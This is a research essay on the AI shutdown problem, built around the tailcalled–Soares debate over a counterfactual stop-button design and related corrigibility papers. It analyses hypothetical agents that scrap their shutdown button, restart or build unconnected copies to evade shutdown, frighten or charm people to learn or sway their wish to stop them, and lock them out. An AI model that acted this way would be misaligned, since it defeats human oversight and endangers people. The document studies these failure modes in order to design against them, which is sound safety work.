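tailcalled found another loophole in B while trying to guess Soares's next objection. The agent can arrange to restart after it shuts down, so that it satisfies B at once and can then pursue V indefinitely. Soares had described a similar plan, in which the agent first builds a copy of itself that isn't connected to the button, then presses the button. tailcalled attributed both the restart and the helpers that carry on after a shutdown to the lack of a measure of the agent's impact. No amount of evidence about what people want will help if the agent can shut down for one minute and then ignore their wishes.

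### Removing the button

Steiner had predicted that a confident agent would destroy the shutdown button, but doubted that the physical button mattered much, because it is the agent's policy that has to respond to people. If the agent does destroy the button, though, people who later change their minds will have lost the hardware as well as the agent's responsiveness.

The operator's absence alone can make the agent this confident. In the earlier example, each hour without a visit multiplies the odds of the stop world by 0.2/0.9. If the hours are independent, four without a visit lower its probability from 50 per cent to about 0.24 per cent. Suppose the button's parts are worth 0.01 under V. Scrapping the button then gains 0.01 in the continue world and loses 0.95 in the stop world, so the agent scraps it once the probability of the stop world falls below about 1 per cent, which happens in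 the fourth hour.

The result changes if people's wishes can arise late, as they can under tailcalled's revised definition of the stop world. Suppose the attempt is equally likely to come at any moment of the run. If none has come by halfway, the odds of the stop world have only halved, and its probability is still one third. The agent keeps the button until about 99 per cent of the run is over. This is a large improvement, but only if the agent expects a definite end and deployment lasts no longer than it expects. As tailcalled admitted, it is unclear how the agent's behaviour should carry over if the simulated runs are much shorter than the real one. tailcalled expected other research to solve this, and thought that a short planning horizon might even help to limit the agent's power.

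An agent that keeps people alive to learn from them loses that reason once it expects to learn nothing more from them, which is also when it loses its reason to keep the button. Any remaining reason to keep them alive must come from V.

### Preparing for both worlds

tailcalled's other remedy is to have the agent optimise single actions instead of a whole policy, so that both terms keep their equal weight however much it has seen. Four quiet hours change nothing. Scrapping the button would still raise V from 1 to 1.01 and cut B from 0.95 to 0, so the total would fall from 1.95 to 1.01, and the agent leaves the button where it is.

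The agent also doesn't shut itself down when somebody presses the button. Leaving a working button alone scores 1.95, while shutting itself down scores 1 on B and 0 on V. The V term describes a world in which the person decides not to press, even if they are already pressing. A commenter had raised this objection to the original proposal, and tailcalled could answer that, under a policy chosen in advance, the press counts as proof of the stop world. That answer doesn't work for an agent that optimises single actions. Because such an agent will let people stop it but won't shut itself down for them, the button has to cut the power without its cooperation.

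tailcalled said that this version had some advantages and some properties that might be problematic, and hoped for a hybrid. One later relative is *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which builds an agent out of subagents. Each of them assumes a different outcome at the shutdown button and has a utility function to match. For controls richer than a button, the post suggests one subagent for every sequence of instructions that people might give.

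*stop buttons and causal graphs* describes an agent that switches off when it sees its button pressed but ignores precursors, such as a hand moving towards the button. Such an agent has no use for cameras, but it also has little reason to look after its button. If somebody leaves the button on the floor, the agent won't avoid standing on it.

### Universe W

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a design called Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, which relies less on watching people and more on predicting how they would answer questions. The AI asks its user questions in a formal language and explains each one in ordinary words. The user can accept or reject each explanation. The AI can also predict an answer instead of asking for it.

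To handle shutdown, Kosoy adds a hypothesis called "universe W", which means roughly that all the AI's assumptions are wrong and it must shut down immediately. The AI starts by giving W a small probability. In W, shutting down is worth far more than anything else, and the design assumes that the user understands the question "W?" perfectly without explanation. The AI shuts down once it considers it likely enough that the user would answer yes at some point in the future, provided that nothing, such as manipulation of the user, has corrupted the answer by then. Kosoy also makes futures with corrupted answers count in favour of shutdown, so that the AI can't escape the rule by deciding that most futures are corrupt.

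W corresponds to the stop world, but it has a low probability and very high stakes, whereas tailcalled used even odds. Suppose shutting down is worth 1,000 in W and carrying on is worth 1 otherwise. The AI should stop once its odds for W reach 1 to 1,000. If it starts at odds of 1 to 10,000, a sign with a ratio of 10 is enough, which is only a little stronger than the operator's walk to the button. The designers have to keep the starting odds below the cutoff, or the AI will shut down as soon as they switch it on.

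The two designs differ most in when a wish for shutdown counts. tailcalled's agent looks for a wish that people already have, and it has an incentive to find out quickly, perhaps even by frightening them. Kosoy's AI can shut down based on a forecast, before the user has noticed anything wrong. It can also shut down without any sign from the user, because any striking pattern that contradicts its built-in assumptions raises the probability of W. A user's silence is therefore weaker evidence that it should keep running, but the design relies heavily on the accuracy of the AI's predictions.

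Kosoy presents W as a way to harden a nearly safe system. If the user would confirm W only after a catastrophe, such as the AI releasing malign subagents, the shutdown comes too late. Kosoy would prefer an AI that undoes everything it has done and then shuts down, but nobody has a satisfactory way to specify the undoing.

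## Provoking people to find out what they want

An agent that only watches people has to wait until they do something informative. It could learn sooner by acting and seeing how they react, as some robot cars do. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes a planner that balances a car's own progress against learning about the driver in the next lane. The car nudges towards that lane, because an attentive driver will brake and a distracted one will carry on. In the simulations of *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car that probed other drivers did better overall than one that learned only by watching.

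Probing can also cause problems. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) tested a robot car that starts to change lane or speeds up to see whether another driver will yield. In three scenarios with plenty of room, it was more efficient than a car that waited, with almost no near-misses. In three others, where it started close to the other car and moving fast, probing led to near-misses. A version with guidance on when to explore held back and had significantly fewer near-misses. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) points out that a robot that always seeks the most information may keep exploring whatever it is unsure about, even where that is unlikely to reveal the person's goal.

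These tests work because the robot doesn't change what it is trying to measure. Its actions affect how the other driver reacts, but not whether that driver is attentive or distracted. An agent could similarly provoke people to find out whether they want it shut down. *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility* (Ryan Carey, 2018) had already raised a similar worry about an earlier design that gives fixed weights to "button pressed" and "button not pressed". Such an AI is in effect curious about the button, and if looking at it leaves any doubt, the AI might dissect or interrogate a human to become slightly more certain.

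### Soares's argument

Soares's first comment under *Stop button* was about a simpler kind of provocation. On Monday, the agent's prospects under V fall below the 1 it could get from B, so it considers frightening people into pressing the button. Soares correctly guessed that the proposal blocks this, because the agent can't move itself into the stop world by changing people's minds. On Tuesday, the agent prepares to kill everyone, because V implies that it should. People want to stop it, but it locks them out because their wish has an ordinary cause and so seems to carry no information about which world the agent is in. Soares asked how people's wishes could count as evidence on Tuesday without giving the agent a reason to produce them on Monday.

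tailcalled replied that training would discourage the locked doors, because people in the simulated stop world could then not reach the button. The agent could satisfy that training by never building a lair, or by leaving it unlocked whenever people want a shutdown. It could also work out which world it is in and lock the doors only in the continue world. For that it would need evidence, and Soares's main argument is about how it would get it:

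1. The agent has a strong instrumental reason to learn which objective is live.
2. If the agent frightens people, they will reach for the button unless something in the setup prevents them. Their reaction therefore reveals which world the agent is in.
3. The agent therefore has a reason to frighten people.

tailcalled accepts the first premise. On the second, tailcalled gave no direct yes or no, but had already rejected the idea behind it. Asked whether the agent should act scary to see if people press, tailcalled had answered "Not really", because the agent believes that the world it is in is the only thing that determines whether they do. If people reach for the button just after the agent frightens them, the agent regards that as a coincidence. So tailcalled also rejects the conclusion.

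At this stage, Soares pictures the agent as believing that a single coin lands at the beginning of time and that an outside force then makes people behave as the coin dictates. The agent can detect this force only when people would otherwise have behaved differently. If the agent does something outrageous and everybody stays calm, it can conclude that the force is holding them back and that it is in the continue world. Soares therefore expected a simple policy to do well in training, in which the agent wakes up, scares the humans, and pursues B if they go for the button and V if they don't. This policy should do better than one that puts resources into both objectives until late in the run.

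tailcalled objected that the force acts constantly, so a day never starts to go one way before something corrects it. Soares replied that this doesn't stop the agent from learning how the coin landed. They were imagining different people in the stop world. Suppose that, left alone, those people have a 20 per cent chance of reaching for the button in a given hour. In Soares's version, frightening them raises the chance to, say, 95 per cent. In tailcalled's, it stays at 20 per cent, because they try to press at a time that has nothing to do with what the agent does. Nobody in the continue world tries to press in either version. Frightening people is informative only if it changes what they do in at least one of the worlds, so the second premise is true of Soares's simulated people and false of tailcalled's.

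### What the test is worth

Suppose Soares is right about the reactions, and a provoked reaction gives a correct sign 95 per cent of the time in either world. In the earlier example, v was 2 and watching people gave a correct sign 80 per cent of the time. If the agent provokes people and acts on the result, its expected value is 0.5 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 2 = 1.425. Watching yields 1.2, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 0.225 to provoke people instead of just watching them.

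It can also watch first and then decide whether to provoke. If the two signs err independently, the value of the test depends on what the agent has already seen:

| What the agent has seen | Expects without the test | Expects with the test | Would pay up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.425 | 0.425 |
| A sign that people want it to continue | 1.60 | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| A sign that people want it to stop | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.34 |

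If the test lowers its utility by 0.2, an agent that has watched people will frighten them only when it has seen signs that they want a shutdown. It has the most reason to obey these people, and it frightens them to make sure that they want one before it gives up V.

These figures include only losses that the agent's objectives count. If V penalises people's distress, the penalty applies only in the continue world, because only B counts in the stop world, and B ignores distress. With even odds, the agent therefore gives the penalty half its weight, and it would accept damage of up to 0.45 to V to provoke people instead of watching them. An agent with v = 9 gains nothing from watching, because the 80 per cent sign falls short of its cutoff of 0.9, but it gains 0.25 from provoking a 95 per cent reaction. A designer who makes V very large therefore gives the agent a reason to prefer provocation.

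### Frightened people and working buttons

tailcalled's practical objection is that frightened people may hide their intentions until they can act without the agent taking revenge. This would make the test less accurate. If about 47 per cent of the people who want a shutdown hide it when frightened, and the other figures stay the same, provoking people is no better than watching them. The objection is plausible for open threats, since someone who believes the agent might kill them has every reason to look contented.

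It is weaker against subtler provocation. In tailcalled's example, the agent seems harmless but pretends that it is about to make the button inaccessible, so anyone who wants to press it has to hurry. tailcalled notes that this only really works once, but once may be enough, because the agent can do something irreversible as soon as it has its answer. Like the car that nudges towards the next lane, the bluff makes people act on a wish they already have, so it doesn't have to change their minds about the agent.

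tailcalled's other objection is the one mentioned earlier, that people who want to press the button and can reach it will simply press it. This can remove the value of the test completely. Suppose, as before, that someone who tries to press a working button succeeds 95 per cent of the time. An agent with v = 2 that leaves the button alone expects 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.475, which is more than it gets by provoking people and acting on the result. If it provokes them anyway and the result points to the stop world, its odds for that world are 19 to 1. It would need more than 40 to 1 before pressing the button itself became better than leaving it to them. It therefore leaves the button alone whatever the test shows, and the test is worth nothing.

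B also gives no credit for stopping early, and tailcalled says that its one-minute limit was meant to prevent this kind of scheming.

But the calculation assumes that the agent loses nothing by keeping the button available, and Soares's argument was about what the agent loses by covering both objectives for a long time. If the agent can raise v from 2 to 2.2 by scrapping the equipment it needs for shutting down, as in an earlier example, the 95 per cent test is useful again. The agent scraps the equipment if the result points to the continue world and leaves the button alone if it points to the stop world. It then expects about 1.546 on average, so the test is worth about 0.07. A working button therefore removes most of the reason to provoke people, and the rest depends on how much the agent could gain by getting rid of the button.

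### Keeping people's reactions out of training

tailcalled's main defence is a rule that enforces the independence assumption in training: what the simulated people do about the button must never depend on anything the agent can change. An agent that frightens them then sees the same behaviour as one that leaves them alone, so training never rewards it for frightening them. tailcalled puts this in terms of gradients, the small adjustments that training makes in whatever direction improves the score. Without a gradient towards acting scary, tailcalled argues, training won't produce an agent that does it.

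The published description of the training broke this rule by mistake. In it, a run could begin with the original model of people and later swap in the modified one, so that the agent wouldn't expect to know immediately which world it was in. Taken literally, this means the agent would spend the first part of a run with people who react to it. tailcalled corrected this in the comments, saying that the run should begin with people who never want to press and may later switch to people who do.

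Soares expected tailcalled to argue that the agent would never consider the test, because nothing in training had rewarded the belief that people react to it. He thought this gave training too much control over what an intelligent agent can work out. He drew an analogy with condoms, which reduce the number of children people have and which natural selection never favoured inventing. Selection favoured general problem-solving and the enjoyment of sex, and people later combined the two to invent condoms. Similarly, an agent that learns to form and test hypotheses because this helps it make paper clips might form one about the people around it and test it by scaring them.

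The rule shows that a correctly built simulation gives the agent no direct reward for provoking people, but an agent trained there might still think of doing so, and real people do react to what an agent does. Soares was willing to set these doubts about training aside and ask whether any set of beliefs would give the agent no reason to run the test, and most of the rest of the exchange was a search for such beliefs.

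### A second coin

tailcalled's correction allowed people's wishes to change during a run, so Soares added a second coin. The first coin determines how people behave at the start. At some later time a second coin lands, people's behaviour switches to match it, and this second coin determines which objective is live. This is the model behind his earlier example of an agent that resists shutdown at first and heeds people after twenty years. The second toss has a half-life of one year, meaning that in each year it has an even chance of happening if it hasn't happened yet.

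After three days, there is only a 0.6 per cent chance that the second toss has happened. After twenty years, the chance that it hasn't is about one in a million. Suppose that people have wanted a shutdown since the first day. In the stop world, they would still want one whenever the second toss happens, because its result would match the wish they already have. In the continue world, they would want one only until the second toss. Each year in which they go on wanting a shutdown therefore doubles the odds of the stop world. If it had to decide immediately, an agent with v = 2 would ignore them for the first year, and one with v = 9 would ignore them for a little over three years. Either may hold out longer if it can wait.

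In this model, only the second toss can change what people want, so if they switch from wanting the agent on to wanting it off, that proves it is in the stop world. It would therefore shut down for someone who turned against it on the third day but resist someone who had objected from the start, although designers have at least as much reason to want it to obey the person who always objected.

One possible repair is to drop the first coin and let people behave naturally until the later toss. Soares pointed out that this makes provocation more useful to the agent. People's wishes are no evidence of which objective applies until the toss, after which they no longer depend on what the agent does. The agent can therefore tell whether the toss has happened by provoking people and seeing whether their wishes change. This gives it a reason to keep some people around as test subjects and to defend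 itself against shutdown until they stop reacting.

### An unknown number of coins

tailcalled's response was the redefinition described earlier, under which the stop world covers every history in which a human ever tries to press the button. This removes the early period in which people's wishes mean nothing, because a single attempt now proves that the agent is in the stop world.

Soares restated this as a new set of beliefs. If the first coin lands tails, nobody will ever want a shutdown and V is live. If it lands heads, B is live and an unknown number of further coins will land at unknown times, each deciding what people want until the next one lands. He suggested three further tosses on average, with a half-life of one year between them. tailcalled agreed this was roughly right but would have chosen different distributions. One problem with Soares's numbers is that B can be live even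 though nobody ever wants the agent off. If there is always at least one further toss, this happens in a quarter of the histories that begin with heads, because none of their further tosses favours shutdown.

Soares asked tailcalled to predict how this agent would find out as quickly as possible which objective currently applied. tailcalled suggested that it would pay close attention to any signal people gave, but couldn't guess what Soares's objection was. Soares answered that it would pick up a human and scare them. If the latest coin toss allows people to want a shutdown, scaring them makes them want one at once, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

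In this model the agent also has a reason to repeat the test. Suppose each coin is fair and a frightened person always reaches for the button when the latest coin allows it. If the person reaches for it, the agent must be in the stop world. If the person stays calm, the probability of the stop world falls only from 1/2 to 1/3, because the latest coin may have landed against shutdown. It falls to 1/5 if the person stays calm after a second toss, and to 1/9 after a third. An agent that wanted to be confident before scrapping its button would have to frighten people several times over several years.

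This argument assumes that the coins determine only whether people can want a shutdown, and that people otherwise react as they normally would. Tailcalled did not see the objection, which Soares took as a sign that tailcalled wanted to drop this assumption and have the coins completely determine what people want.

### One random path

In Soares's final version, the agent is certain that the strength of people's wish to shut it down varies randomly over time, and that nothing it does affects this strength. B is live if the strength ever rises above a fixed threshold, and V is live otherwise.

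This gives the agent no reason to frighten people, because it believes frightening them can't change how strongly they want a shutdown at any given time. Soares agreed that such an agent would watch people very closely but would not try to manipulate them about the button. He wrote "I can't break this one in 30s", counted that as progress, and said he had updated his views accordingly.

tailcalled, however, objected to the version in which infinitely many coin tosses make up the path. With endless tosses, people are practically certain to want a shutdown at some point. The agent would then know from the start that B was live and would press the button immediately. If people's wishes depended on one fair toss a year, for example, the chance that nobody had wanted a shutdown after ten years would be less than one in a thousand.

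The objection doesn't apply to every random path. Suppose the chance that people will want a shutdown, if they haven't wanted one before, is 1/4 in the first year and halves each year after that. The chance that they never want one is then about 58 per cent, even over an infinite run. A designer could also give half the probability to paths that never reach the threshold, which would restore the even odds of the original proposal. So the final version needs a suitable distribution as well as independence, and Soares's summary doesn't specify a distribution.

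tailcalled considered a different repair, related to the earlier idea of optimising single actions instead of a whole policy, but worried that the agent might then not respect past attempts to press the button.

Soares said he would not be shocked if someone thought for five minutes and found a clever strategy that broke the final version. The bluff about the disappearing button may be one. The agent believes that it can't affect how strongly people want a shutdown, but it may still be able to affect when they show it. Someone whose wish is already above the threshold may be waiting for a convenient moment, and telling them that the button is about to disappear would prompt them to act sooner. To rule this out, the agent would have to believe that it can't affect what people do about the button, as tailcalled's training rule requires.

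### What Soares still doubted

Soares thought the proposal had "the core of a good idea in it". An agent that believes it can't affect people's wish to shut it down has no reason to deceive them about whether its purposes conflict with theirs. But he also thought the proposal contained unnecessary parts, and it did little to make him expect a satisfying solution.

After talking to a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares concluded that the idea was essentially the same as a simpler one already familiar there. In MIRI's version, a single hidden variable outside the physical world determines whether the agent should shut down. The agent doesn't regard the button as evidence about this variable, but acts as if the variable were true when somebody presses the button. tailcalled's agent does regard the button as evidence, but doesn't believe that its own actions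 can affect whether anyone presses it. Soares thought this gave tailcalled's agent an additional reason to keep the button, but made its beliefs less accurate and more fragile.

He still didn't believe that training in altered simulations would produce an agent with these beliefs. A useful general rule is that when something stable changes sharply just after you act, you may have caused the change. An agent that applied this rule to real people would suspect that it controlled which objective was in effect, and would again have a reason to manipulate them. tailcalled expected training to teach the agent an exception to the rule.

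Soares was also uncomfortable with an agent that relies on a false belief, because others can exploit it. Anyone could win money from such an agent by betting that people will want it shut down as soon as it starts acting scary. In tailcalled's more dangerous version, someone offers the agent $100,000 to do something very unsafe, payable if nobody shuts it down. The agent believes that its conduct has no effect on whether people want a shutdown, so it doesn't expect the unsafe act to reduce its chance of being paid.

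Carey had worked out a related case for the earlier design, which he credits to Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah. Someone puts a finger on the button, which leads to a press 99 per cent of the time, and offers the AI a coupon worth $1 if the button stays up. The coupon is worth about one cent, but an AI that gives equal weight to both positions of the button will pay up to 50 cents for it. Carey considers letting the AI learn from the finger, but such an AI can also become wrongly convinced that no press is coming and resist shutdown, so he proposes a minimum weight for the case in which someone presses the button. This reduces the bad bets but can't eliminate them.

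tailcalled's agent already learns from the finger, so it would not overpay for this coupon. It also has little use for money in the stop world, and Carey notes that bad bets matter less when shutting down takes few resources. Losing money may therefore be a tolerable cost of the design. Offers that reward the agent for dangerous behaviour are a more serious problem, because people bear the damage whether or not the agent eventually stops.

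An agent's false beliefs about the button can also lead it to manipulate people. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* describes an agent that prepares for the button to stay up even though people are trying to press it. Those people might then use bombs instead, so the agent prefers a policy that prevents this, for instance by manipulating them psychologically. tailcalled's design avoids this case if the simulated people in the continue world want the agent to run. If they merely don't try to press the button, they might still use bombs.

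The same difficulty came up later in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, whose subagents also treat the button as independent of what people do. One commenter argued that taking bad bets because of false beliefs makes an agent less competent, and that a solution to the shutdown problem should avoid this. Another thought the losses might be acceptable, but suggested adding a subagent that uses the true model of the world and whose only goal is to win bets against the others. This would correct the agent's odds, but the commenter had no argument either way on whether it would also give the agent a reason to influence the button.

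## When people's wishes depend on what the agent does

Soares's agent frightens people to find out whether they want a shutdown. If people's wishes depend on what the agent does, it can also frighten or charm them to change those wishes, and so determine which objective applies. Its reasons for changing people's wishes differ from its reasons for finding them out, and an agent that values V highly gains far more from changing them.

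### Finding out and bringing about

An agent cannot choose in advance which way evidence will move its beliefs. In the earlier example, a visit from the operator would raise its probability for the stop world to 0.89, and an hour without one would lower it to 0.18. Weighted by their chances, these come to 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, the agent's starting probability. With a frightening test whose reactions are right 95 per cent of the time, the probability will go to 0.95 or 0.05 with equal chances, so the average is still 0.50. An agent that would much rather be in the continue world can look for evidence, but it can't plan for that evidence to favour the continue world.

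Now suppose that the agent's acts set the chance q that people come to want a shutdown, and that the agent will learn their wish and act on it. Shutting down is worth 1 and optimising V is worth v, so its expected utility is

q + (1 − q)v = v − q(v − 1).

The agent gains by making people less likely to want a shutdown if v is above 1, and more likely to want one if v is below 1.

| v | Expects if q = 0.1 | Expects if q = 0.5 | Expects if q = 0.9 |
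|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

An agent with v = 9 gains 3.2 by charming people until q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, whereas perfect information about their wishes was worth only 0.5 to it. Lowering q by this much is worth more than perfect information for any v above 2.25. The agent has no reason to raise or lower q only when v = 1, and v changes whenever the agent's prospects change.

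### Rigged and influenced learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues define the distinction for agents that learn their objective while they pursue it. A learning process here is a rule that assigns probabilities to the candidate objectives based on everything the agent has done and seen. The process is uninfluenceable if the environment fixes how likely each objective is, so that the agent's experience only helps it work out which environment it is in. It is unriggable if the agent's policy does not change the expected average of the candidate objectives, weighted by the probabilities the agent ends up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that the operator's visit could not shift the average of 0.50.

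Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the first answer. If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact, and the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on a small grid. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. They took the mother's answer as the correct one and compared the robot with a second robot that pursues whatever the mother would say if asked:

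| Parents' answers | What the first robot learns to do | Its own estimate of its score | Its correct score | Second robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

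The most worrying case for a stop button is the one in which both parents would say "doctor". The robot can predict that answer, but its objective still gives "banker" half the weight until somebody tells it otherwise, so it avoids talking to them. Similarly, an agent whose objective switches to B only when somebody asks it to stop has a reason to avoid anyone who might ask. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because asking here changes the agent's objective as well as its beliefs about that objective.

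Keeping q fixed would not prevent manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that can swap the two possible rewards before a coin decides which colour it plays. Each reward keeps its 50 per cent chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. A shutdown agent could do something similar. Suppose a shutdown is worth 1, V is worth 3 on good days and 1 on bad days, the two kinds of day are equally common, and people want a shutdown half the time regardless. The agent expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. If it behaves badly on the bad days, so that people want to stop it on exactly those days, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, even though people still want a shutdown half the time. To exclude this, a designer needs an uninfluenceable process, which tailcalled's independence assumption supplies inside the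 simulation.

Armstrong and colleagues can make any learning process uninfluenceable by tying it to a counterfactual. If an agent is told to pursue whatever objective somebody writes in an envelope in an hour, it can write the objective itself. If it must instead pursue the objective somebody would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. The drawback for a stop button is that the agent would ignore people's objections to what it has actually done. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs, as a stop button is meant to let them do.

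### The missing arrow

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects to distinguish an agent's incentive to observe something from its incentive to control it. Let D be the agent's decision, W people's wish and U the agent's utility. The agent may have an incentive to observe W but none to control it. It can have an incentive to control W only if a chain of arrows runs from D through W to U.

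In tailcalled's simulation, arrows run from people's wish, W, to what they do and to U, because the wish determines which objective is in effect. The simulation assumes that W is independent of what the agent does, D, so no arrow runs from D to W. The agent therefore has a reason to observe W but no way to gain by controlling it. Adding that arrow would complete the path from D through W to U, so the agent could gain by influencing what people wish.

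Everitt and colleagues also define a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy reacts to changes in a variable, and they note that designers may want an agent to have one for its shutdown button. The diagrams can show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. When v = 1, for example, the chain exists but the agent gains nothing by changing people's minds. Leaving out the arrow to W also doesn't rule out provocation, such as the bluff about the disappearing button, because Everitt and colleagues count better information at the time of the decision as one of the possible benefits of control.

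*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a more everyday example. A robot at the door of a concert venue hands out wristbands marked "18 AND OVER", and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It can check a customer's ID, and a human rechecks one customer in a hundred at random. If the designers reward only the work at the door, the robot gives wristbands to people who look old enough. If they reward only the work at the bar, it serves exactly the people with wristbands. If they reward both, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. The wristband is then no longer evidence of age, because the robot decides who gets one and is rewarded for serving them. People's consent to keep an agent running can likewise stop being evidence that it should run, if the agent can influence that consent and benefits from it.

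Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two repairs. One replaces "has a wristband" with "would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". They point out that this kind of repair doesn't help people who want control over the agent in the actual world. The other bases the reward for serving drinks on the customers whom the human rechecks. The robot can't influence or predict which customers those are, so it treats every customer as if the human were going to check. This is close to tailcalled's method, in which the agent earns its score in simulations where something outside its control has fixed people's wishes. Both methods depend on the agent being unable to tell the rechecked customers or the simulations from ordinary cases.

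*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes the arrow from D to W in its model of the shutdown problem. The agent acts once before the human decides whether to request a shutdown and once afterwards. For example, a chatbot that maximises conversation time can steer the user away from ending the chat, and it can open a new window if the user ends it anyway. Carey and Everitt call an agent obedient if it would certainly shut down under an intervention that sets the request to "stop". A chatbot could pass this test and still talk every user out of making the request. They also report that indifference methods remove the incentive to influence the request but give the agent no reason to inform the human properly, so an agent with no incentive to lie about its plans may also have no incentive to disclose them.

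### Whose wish counts when wishes change

AI systems can change what real people want, and they do. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when designers ignore this. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. A system that aims to satisfy whatever Bob wants at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that sticks to his initial wishes does not convert him, but it would have kept him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one.

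Designers of a stop button must also choose which wishes the agent counts. If it counts people's current wishes, it has a reason to influence them. If it counts only the wishes they had before it acted, it will ignore anyone who comes to want it shut down because of something it did. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which wishes count, and found that each one either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the AI's best option is to do nothing. Excessive caution is easier to accept in a stop button than in an assistant, because shutting down does little harm in most cases, but a solution to the shutdown problem also has to leave the agent useful.

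### Monday and Tuesday

Soares's Monday and Tuesday stories show both sides of this choice. On Monday v has fallen below 1, so by the formula above the agent should raise q by frightening people. It doesn't frighten them, because it believes that only an outside intervention can make B count. On Tuesday the same belief leads it to lock out people who have seen it preparing to kill them, which gets them killed.

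tailcalled's reply, that training would discourage the locked doors, depends on how training generates its data. Each run plays out the agent's current policy, including anything in it that would turn real people against the agent, before the designers swap in people who want to press the button. Some runs may therefore contain an agent that has built a fortress, followed by people who try to reach the button. If the agent has locked them out, it scores nothing on B, even though these people appear to have an ordinary reason to object. Training therefore never rewards the agent for dismissing a wish because it has an obvious cause.

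tailcalled added that an intervention which makes people do what they are already doing changes nothing. Once people are trying to press the button, what will happen is the same as what would happen if they tried, so the B term covers real attempts as well as simulated ones.

This is a good answer for an agent that keeps reasoning as it did in training. Such an agent treats people's wish for shutdown as evidence about whether it should shut down, and not as something its earlier actions can cause. But an intelligent agent may notice that people's opposition regularly follows its misdeeds in the real world, whereas in the simulation it did so only by coincidence.

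### Neither world

Outside training, no intervention makes people want a shutdown or prevents them from wanting one. Soares imagined an agent that first checks which intervention is in force, finds no sign of either, and concludes that it has left training. Its objective doesn't cover this case, because it appears to be in neither the stop world nor the continue world. If training had given it exactly the intended objective, Soares expected it to prepare for an intervention that might still come, and to prevent people from shutting it down until then. If training had given it only a collection of desires that happened to work in the simulations, it would pursue whichever still applied.

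An agent that waits for an intervention could be very hard to stop. As in one of Soares's coin models, it has a reason to keep people around as test subjects until their wishes stop responding to what it does. Real people's wishes never stop responding, so it would go on testing them and resisting shutdown indefinitely. Giving up on the evidence and returning to even odds would not help, since an agent with v above 1 would then optimise V whatever people wanted.

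In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled accepts that the objection is serious for tasks beyond the stop button. The AI that orders food for a meetup learned from simulated guests who voice their preferences at random times, whereas real guests complain about a dish just after the AI suggests it. Suppose a complaint has a 10 per cent chance of directly following a suggestion if the timing is random, and a 90 per cent chance if guests are reacting to the AI. Each complaint that directly follows a suggestion then multiplies the odds that they are reacting by 9. An AI that initially gave this a 1 in 10,000 chance would consider it about 86 per cent likely after five such complaints. It would then have no reason to heed the guests, because it had treated their words only as clues to the secret target dish.

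tailcalled had expected training to teach the AI an exception, so that it would never apply its general understanding of human reactions to these particular statements. The follow-up explains why the exception may not hold. An AI that drops it after five coincidences in a row loses reward only in training runs that contain five by chance. If every run had five objections, that would be one run in 100,000, so training would hardly discourage the AI from dropping the exception. tailcalled draws the general rule that the situation an AI will really face should not look like an astronomical coincidence by the standards of its training.

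tailcalled still thinks the stop button may escape, because the agent shuts down as soon as people turn against it and so sees little evidence that they are reacting. With the figures above, a single coincidence raises the odds only to about 9 in 10,000. This is plausible if the first sign of opposition is an attempt to press the button. But the agent also has a strong incentive to watch people for precursors, and their wish to stop it may rise and fall with its conduct many times before anyone reaches for the button. The more closely it watches, the sooner it will notice the pattern.

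### Would a capable learner notice?

Soares and tailcalled disagreed about how an intelligent system would treat an exception to an otherwise reliable rule. Soares thought it would look for an explanation. Everything else in the simulation obeys ordinary cause and effect, he argued, so an agent that found its behaviour had no effect on people's wishes would infer that some strange force was acting on their brains. He distrusted any scheme that relies on an AI failing to work out what is going on.

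tailcalled knew of no proof that intelligent systems must reason this way, and observed that most people live comfortably with unexplained exceptions. A neural network has plenty of spare connections, and one of them could cancel its usual prediction whenever the prediction concerns opposition to the AI. If a generalisation fails in every training run, the network simply learns that it fails there. tailcalled did allow that the result might be something in between, and that a network which learns about individual personalities while it is in use would be more likely to notice that people react.

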